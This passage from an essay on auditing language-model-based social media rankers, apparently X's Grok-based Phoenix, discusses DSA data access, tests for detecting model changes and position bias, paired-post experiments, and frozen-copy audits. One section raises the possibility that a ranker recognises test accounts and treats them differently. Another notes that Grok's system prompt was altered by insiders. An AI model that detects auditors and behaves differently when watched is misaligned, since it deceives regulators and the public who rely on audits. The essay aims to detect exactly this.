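The Commission is now investigating X's ranker. It opened proceedings on X in December 2023 and extended them in January 2026 to cover the risks of X's announced switch to a Grok-based recommender. At the same time, it opened a further investigation into the Grok chatbot, a matter Vergnolle had treated as unresolved in early December. The recommender inquiry may be the best chance anyone outside X has had to learn how Phoenix behaves with its full set of trained parameters. However, the public will see only what the Commission chooses to publish, and in the TikTok case it keeps its specific tests secret.

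Courts have so far dealt mostly with which companies must obey these rules. The EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their designation as very large platforms, and both have appealed. In October 2026 it rejected a similar challenge by the pornography site Stripchat. Amazon had earlier won a temporary delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that delay.

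Also in October, X lost a case in Ireland's High Court in which it claimed that Coimisiún na Meán was exceeding its powers. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports that the dispute was about users' complaints. It also matters for data access because the same regulator decides most researchers' applications, and platforms that dislike its decisions are likely to go to the same courts. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA. If a platform refuses to give a researcher public data, complaining to a regulator may therefore be the only certain remedy.

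### Access outside the EU

The United States appears to have no federal law comparable to Article 40. Minnesota's disclosure law covers platforms' product experiments, but doesn't let researchers request data for their own studies. American researchers can apply for data under the DSA, but only to study risks to Europeans. Otherwise they depend largely on access that companies choose to give and can withdraw. X ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

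British researchers face the same difficulty. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work. She worked for an expert taskforce that published its final report in September 2026. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the taskforce found that researchers still face significant barriers, and it proposed steps towards a secure system of access.

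Australia is considering broader duties for platforms under its Digital Duty of Care Bill, introduced in October 2026 (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). A duty of care makes a company responsible for preventing harm. Researchers could check whether it had done so only if the law also gave them data or the regulator published its own findings.

### What to request when the ranker is a language model

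An auditor applying for data under Article 40(4) of the DSA must first identify a risk to study. Political amplification fits the category of harm to civic discourse and elections. Sexual content can fall under the protection of minors or gender-based violence, and manipulative content under physical and mental well-being. The auditor must then show that each record requested is necessary for studying that risk.

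A recital in the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties by themselves. The act's binding articles require platforms to supply whatever information researchers need to understand the data they receive.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it | Closest wording in the delegated act | Does it reach the record? |
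|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | To count who saw what | "Individual-level content exposure" | Yes |
| Logged scores | To see how the ranker treated each candidate post | "Data related to content recommendations" | Probably, if the platform kept them |
| Label definitions | To know what a label such as "sexual" means | "Codebooks" | Yes, if the request covers the labels |
| Model versions | To match each result to the model that produced it | "Changelogs" and "architectural documentation" | Probably for the history, less clearly for the model itself |
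| Prompts | To see what the platform told the model to do | None | Arguably |

Exposure logs are the most valuable item, and the law's wording covers them best. A useful log would record each impression's time, position in the feed and source (in-network or out-of-network), the viewer's age group, a code in place of the viewer's name, the ranker version and any experiment the viewer was in. An auditor could use these fields to calculate amplification ratios for real users on phones, including teenagers, without running sock-puppet accounts.

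Logged scores should cover rejected candidates as well as the posts people saw, because the rejected candidates provide a baseline that outsiders have never had for a live platform. Storing every score would be expensive. A platform that handles 100 million feed requests a day and scores 2,000 candidates for each would produce 200 billion scores a day. A random sample of one request in 10,000 would still contain 20 million scores a day, enough for most audits. A platform that says full logging is impractical could therefore keep a sample, but the law's wording doesn't clearly require it to.

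If a labelling model marks posts by following an instruction that describes sexual content, that instruction is in effect the codebook for the label, so an auditor who receives the labels has a strong argument for receiving the instruction too. The same argument applies to a prompted ranker, because nobody can properly interpret its scores without knowing its prompt. The platform could object that disclosure would create a significant vulnerability, but it would then have to notify the regulator and, where possible, offer alternative information, such as a summary of the prompt. A summary might omit the phrase that causes a skew, so an auditor should ask to see the exact text under secure conditions.

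The definition of data that Booking.com and Amazon proposed would probably exclude prompts, because they are text and not numbers. The final wording suggests that prompts do count as data, since its examples include documentation of moderation systems and it allows for new kinds of data in future. But no regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether they do.

To track model versions, an auditor needs a dated list of every change to the model, its prompt and its weights, including retraining. To test how an old version treated matched posts from two parties, the auditor would also have to run that version or have the platform run it. The delegated act's wording does not clearly give researchers the right to do either.

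## What new problems do language-model rankers create for auditors?

An auditor with all of those records could still misjudge a language-model ranker. The platform may have rewritten the prompt since it made the records, or the model might have picked different posts from the same set if they had arrived in another order. These problems affect the four designs to different degrees, and there are much better tests for some of the problems than for others.

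### Changes overnight

An audit takes weeks, but a platform can change its ranker in minutes. It may only need to edit one sentence of the prompt in a prompted ranker, an action weight in an engagement-trained transformer, or, with a labelling model, the definition of a label or the penalty attached to it. A generative recommender usually has to be retrained, but the platform can still swap in the new model overnight.

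X changes its ranking often. In mid-July 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was prioritizing posts from people who follow each other. A day later, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described a boost for replies under friends' posts. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes on 20 October.

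Some changes happen without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which X's Grok chatbot ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any question. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. All three involved the chatbot, not Phoenix, but a rogue employee could alter a ranking prompt in the same way, and users would be less likely to notice.

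The best test on a live platform is to record the feeds of a fixed panel of accounts every day. A jump in political posts may only mean that there was more political news, so the auditor should also record each account's chronological feed, as in this invented example.

| | Political share, chronological feed | Political share, ranked feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20% | 24% | 1.2 |
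| Day after a candidate withdraws | 30% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Day after the platform edits its prompt | 20% | 36% | 1.8 |

Major news can also move the ratio, for instance if people reply to it unusually often. A ratio that stays high after the story fades is better evidence of a change in the ranker. Accounts also change as they age, so the auditor should add a few new ones every week. If old and new accounts shift on the same day, ageing can't be the reason.

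If the auditor can query the model directly, a fixed panel of posts is more precise, because the posts don't change with the news. But testing for a change every day at the usual 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles this with e-values, measures of evidence that an auditor can keep accumulating and check at any time.

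Suppose a model normally picks a certain post in half of all queries, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the model picks the post, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever it doesn't. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however long the test runs. If the rate has risen to 60%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 queries. The score shrinks while nothing changes, so the auditor should restart it regularly, perhaps every month. The one-in-twenty limit then applies to each month separately.

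Chauvin and colleagues developed a test for changes in the model itself. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word), and record the probabilities it assigned to the most likely tokens. They repeat this many times in two periods and compare each token's average log probability. They then shuffle the records between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The test could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

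The test works only if the service reveals its probabilities, as 23% of those on one large marketplace did. These included all the xAI models available there, so outsiders could watch the Grok models that the company sells, but not the copy that labels posts on X, whose prompts are secret. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's replies. It uses prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, because a slight change in the model can then change the result. Posts that a ranker picks about half the time would serve the same purpose in a panel. An alarm from any of these tests shows that the model has changed, but the auditor has to repeat the full audit to learn whether its political leaning has changed.

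Auditors can roughly check labelling models using X's summary of each user's labels. Only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download the summary, according to Slashdot's extract from TechCrunch. An auditor could publish similar harmless posts every month and see whether the labels change, although the summary gives only combined figures.

Auditors can also use published code to decide what to measure. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the early December release, describes a rule that X had built but not switched on. The rule, which X calls "negativity", would impose a 70% cut on out-of-network posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X switches it on, out-of-network posts with 8 reposts per 100 likes should suddenly become rarer in feeds than those with 6. An auditor who counted both every day could detect the change even if X didn't announce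 it.

### The same posts in a different order

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, partly because chatbots are usually designed to choose among likely words at random. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities of those words also vary slightly, because a server processes many people's requests together and sends successive requests to different chips.

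The order of the posts is a bigger problem for prompted rankers, which read the candidates as a list. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small open models a person's history with films or books and 25 candidates to rank. They repeated each query with the candidates in 20 random orders. They took the rankings from the model's probabilities and not from its written answers, which removed the randomness in choosing words. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

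τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.70, so 15% to 21% of pairs swapped places when only the order of the input list changed. The researchers also tested three remedies.

| Method | Queries per ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
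|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 15% to 21% |
| Combine three shuffled lists | 3 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 10% to 14% |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 8% to 12% |
| Correct for the positions the model favours | Up to 10 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 44% to 47% |

The last method gave the least consistent rankings, although it was the best at putting a relevant item in the top five. In the setting where the researchers examined exposure, it also gave every position in the list a fairly equal chance of reaching the top. Auditors can't treat equal chances as proof of consistency, since a ranker that picked at random would also produce them. However, Kendall's tau counts all 300 pairs, including those at the bottom that a reader would never reach, so an audit of a feed should also measure how much the top ten changes. The models tested had 3 to 7 billion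 parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

The standard test is to shuffle the candidates, repeat the query and compare the results, as the same team did in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025). Pagan and colleagues had each model rank each pool only once per prompt. Because they drew the pools at random, the effects of order should largely cancel out in their averages, but their data can't show how often a model would reverse its decision about a particular post.

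Their prompt also numbered the posts from 1 to 100 and asked the model to return numbers, so a preference for the seventh place in the list would look the same as a preference for the number 7. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), which had models rank job candidates, separates the two by varying both the order and the identifiers. An auditor can separate them by giving each post a random code.

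Shuffling can also hide a bias that real users would experience. Suppose a model takes 6 of its 10 picks from the second half of a list of 100 posts, whatever the posts contain. Each party has 50 posts, and the platform's sorting puts 35 of Party A's and 15 of Party B's in the second half. Party A then gets 5.4 of the 10 places on average and Party B gets 4.6. In a shuffled test, each party would average 5. The auditor therefore needs random orders to isolate the effect of a post's content, but must also test the platform's own order to measure the bias in users' feeds.

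Phoenix avoids this problem because it scores each candidate in isolation, although small numerical fluctuations could still swap two posts with nearly equal scores. An auditor can't repeat a query on X by refreshing the feed, because X removes posts the person has already seen or was recently served. A better test uses twin accounts that follow the same people, behave identically and open the app at the same moment. A difference between left-wing and right-wing accounts is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual difference between twins.

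The other designs need different versions of the test. X's check for coordinated spam gives a labelling model several replies at once, so the order of the replies could affect the labels. A generative recommender has no list of candidates to shuffle. The auditor can submit the same viewing history many times but should not shuffle it, because the order of viewing is real information.

### Pairs of posts that differ in one respect

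Political bias can enter through a post's wording and topic even when the ranker can't see the author. An auditor can test whether a feature of a post affects the ranking by writing two versions that differ only in that feature. The auditor puts version A in a list of other posts and asks the ranker to choose, then repeats the query with version B in the same place. Here is an invented result for 1,000 such pairs.

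| | Model picks B | Model does not pick B |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks A | 60 | 130 |
| Model does not pick A | 90 | 720 |

The 780 pairs in which the model treated both versions alike can't show which one it prefers. McNemar's test uses only the other 220:

(130 − 90)² ÷ (130 + 90) = 1,600 ÷ 220 ≈ 7.3

If the model had no preference, a difference at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The preference is moderate. The model picked version A 19% of the time and version B 15%, a ratio of 1.27. An auditor would need about 1,100 pairs to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points, and about 17,000 pairs for a difference of 1 point.

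Some of the 220 disagreements may be due to run-to-run variation, which the auditor can measure by submitting the same version twice. Random variation adds about equally to both sides, so it makes a preference harder to detect but doesn't create one. Reusing a few templates is more dangerous because the test will overstate the evidence. If the auditor makes 1,000 pairs by inserting 50 names into 20 sentences, one odd sentence can affect 50 pairs.

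The hardest part is writing pairs of posts that differ only in the attribute being tested. If an auditor changes "Republicans want to cut taxes" to "Democrats want to cut taxes", the new sentence is less typical of what people write, so the model might rank it lower because it is implausible rather than because it mentions Democrats. Replacing Donald Trump with Kamala Harris changes the person's fame, gender and office as well as the party. A dull sentence such as "The senator, a Democrat, opened a bridge" avoids these problems, but very few political posts resemble it.

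I would use both kinds of pair, because the dull ones isolate the effect of party and the realistic ones show whether the result matters in practice. People from both parties should first rate each version for plausibility and tone, without knowing the test's purpose, so that the auditor can discard unequal pairs. The auditor should also include pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. If the model strongly prefers one version in those pairs, something is wrong with the test.

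The same method works for other content. To test for manipulation, an auditor could compare an offer that includes a false deadline with one that includes a harmless sentence of the same length instead. For sexual content, the auditor could compare two pictures of the same adult model in the same pose, one in a coat and one in swimwear. Those pictures also differ in season and setting, so testing several outfits would be better than relying on one pair.

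Paired posts work best with rankers that read the content, such as prompted rankers, labelling models, and systems like LinkedIn's that turn text into numbers to find candidates. The published version of Phoenix looks posts up by their identifiers, so a change of wording probably affects its rankings mainly through labels and readers' reactions. Testing pairs on X itself is also difficult. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists repeated text as counting against a post, so X might penalise both versions for being nearly identical.

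### When the chronological feed disappears

A platform can remove the usual baseline whichever design it uses. X began ranking its Following tab in November 2025, and Social Media Today reported that the app would also open on the For You feed even if the person had last used the Following tab. X said the ranking might matter less for people who follow fewer than 200 accounts. A sock puppet that follows 14 accounts could therefore see an almost chronological Following feed while most real users see a heavily ranked one.

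Before an audit, researchers should check which feeds people can still select on each kind of device and account. In February, tests reported in PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) found that only paying subscribers could sort the Following tab by "Most recent" in X's phone apps, although people without a subscription could still do so on the website. Researchers running an experiment on phones might therefore have to buy subscriptions for participants, which could change other parts of the participants' experience.

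Auditors also need to check any option called "Most recent". They can test whether its posts appear in time order, using the time of the repost for shared posts. A feed in the correct order may still leave posts out, so auditors should also check it against the profiles of the followed accounts.

If no chronological feed remains, an auditor can rebuild one from those profiles, but it will miss posts that users deleted before the auditor collected them. Grok suggested that an X user put all the accounts they followed in a list and read that instead. An auditor would have to check the list for order and completeness in the same way. In the EU, auditors can also use the feed that doesn't profile users.

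### When the labeller makes the ranker's mistakes

Many audits use a language model to label posts. If the ranker is a language model too, both may misjudge the same posts. This matters most for prompted rankers and for filters that rely on labelling models, because their decisions depend directly on how a model interprets a post. It matters less for an engagement-trained transformer, which learns from how people engage with posts.

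Suppose a pool of 1,000 posts includes 100 hostile posts from the left and 100 equally hostile ones from the right. A model flags 60 of the left-wing posts and 90 of the right-wing ones as hostile, and flags nothing else. The ranker uses this model to remove hostile posts, and the auditor uses the same model to measure the result.

| | Hostile posts in the pool | Hostile posts left in the feed |
|---|---|---|
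| According to the model | 150 | 0 |
| According to people | 200 | 50 |
| Of which left-wing | 100 | 40 |
| Of which right-wing | 100 | 10 |

Fifty hostile posts would remain in the feed, four-fifths of them from the left, but the auditor would report that the filter worked perfectly. Checking the labels against people's judgements in the original pool would not reveal the full problem, because the model detects 75% of the hostile posts there. It detects none of those in the feed, because the ranker has already removed every hostile post that the model can detect.

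The auditor should therefore have people label random samples from both the pool and the feed. A sample of 400 posts from this feed would put the hostile share at about 6%, give or take 2 points. The labellers should include people from both parties, and the auditor should report the two groups' answers separately if they disagree.

Using another company's model as the labeller helps less than one might expect. Pagan and colleagues found that models from three companies had broadly similar biases, and suggest that similar training data is the reason. Two models that agree on a label may both be right, or they may have learned the same mistake.

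### Do test accounts get special treatment?

A capable model may recognise test accounts and give them different feeds from those of real people. Auditors can check for this by recruiting donors who agree to share their current feeds, creating test accounts that copy the donors' follows and recent actions, and comparing the two groups' feeds over the same days.

Suppose 8% of the posts in the donors' ranked feeds are toxic, compared with 4% in the puppets' ranked feeds. If their chronological feeds have equal shares of toxic posts, the accounts they follow don't explain the gap, but the donors' longer histories might. The auditor can test this by recruiting people who joined the platform as recently as the puppets did. If 4% of the posts in these newcomers' ranked feeds are toxic, account age is the likely explanation. If 8% are toxic, the platform is probably treating the puppets differently,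 although it may have flagged them as ordinary spam accounts without recognizing the audit.

### Withholding one component

Auditors outside the platform can't answer some questions, such as whether a skew comes from the prompt or the labels. A platform could answer them by withholding a single component from randomly chosen users, which Twitter's holdout did not do.

| Design | Component to withhold | What the comparison would show |
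|---|---|---|
| Engagement-trained transformer | Out-of-network posts, or the extra weight on replies | Whether the skew comes from the choice of candidates or from rewarding replies |
| Labelling model | The penalty attached to one label | Which authors and subjects lose exposure because of the label |
| Prompted ranker | One sentence of the prompt | What that sentence adds |
| Generative recommender | Training on the score for good lists | Whether that score favours certain content |

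Auditors would not get a neutral comparison by replacing a prompted ranker's whole prompt with "Rank these posts", because the models Pagan and colleagues tested had strong preferences with that prompt too.

The effects of separate components may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose political posts make up 20% of the feed with neither a new ranking order nor out-of-network posts, 22% with only the new order, 24% with only the out-of-network posts, and 30% with both. Removing the out-of-network posts from the full system lowers the share by 8 points, and removing the new order lowers it by 6. These reductions total 14 points, but the two components together added only 10. To show that the components strengthen each other, a platform needs a test group for each of the four versions of the feed.

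Withholding a filter for sexual or harmful posts from some users as a test could hurt them. The platform can more safely compute two feeds for the same request, one with the filter and one without, and show only the filtered one. Comparing the feeds shows which posts the filter removes and whom it affects. It doesn't show how people would have reacted to the unfiltered feed, but auditors can answer most questions about amplification without knowing that.

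### Querying a frozen copy

Outside auditors would learn most about the ranker itself if they could query a frozen copy, a saved version that the platform no longer changes. The copy would need to include the trained model, prompts, label definitions and weights. Morosini and colleagues note that an auditor of a live platform can't query the ranker again with altered inputs and has to watch what happens to real accounts instead. With a frozen copy, the auditor could submit the same person's history twice, changing only the declared age, and compare the scores. All the tests with repeated queries and paired posts would become possible for every design, including Phoenix.

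The platform could let approved auditors send queries to the model and receive scores, without handing over the model itself. A limit on the number of queries would make the model harder to copy. Auditors could use invented user histories, or those of donors who had agreed to this use.

Researchers can develop their tests on the small frozen model that X released in May. xAI's *Phoenix*, the documentation for the January release, describes the code as "representative of the model used internally" apart from changes that help it run at scale. But the same code can produce very different rankings depending on how the model is trained.

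An auditor would also have to confirm that the frozen copy matches the live ranker. Puppets and donors could record their feeds on a day the platform doesn't know in advance. The platform would then supply the candidates and user histories it had logged for those feeds, and the auditor would run them through the copy. If the copy reproduced 1,000 randomly chosen feeds, apart from swaps between nearly tied posts, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of feeds came from a different system. Outside reviewers could use this procedure for the check Musk promised in July.

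A frozen copy of the ranker is much better than a live feed for finding out what an update did. If the same user histories and candidate posts produce feeds that are 24% political with October's copy and 30% political with November's, the change in the ranker caused the whole difference. A frozen copy can't show how people respond to a feed or how their responses later change it.
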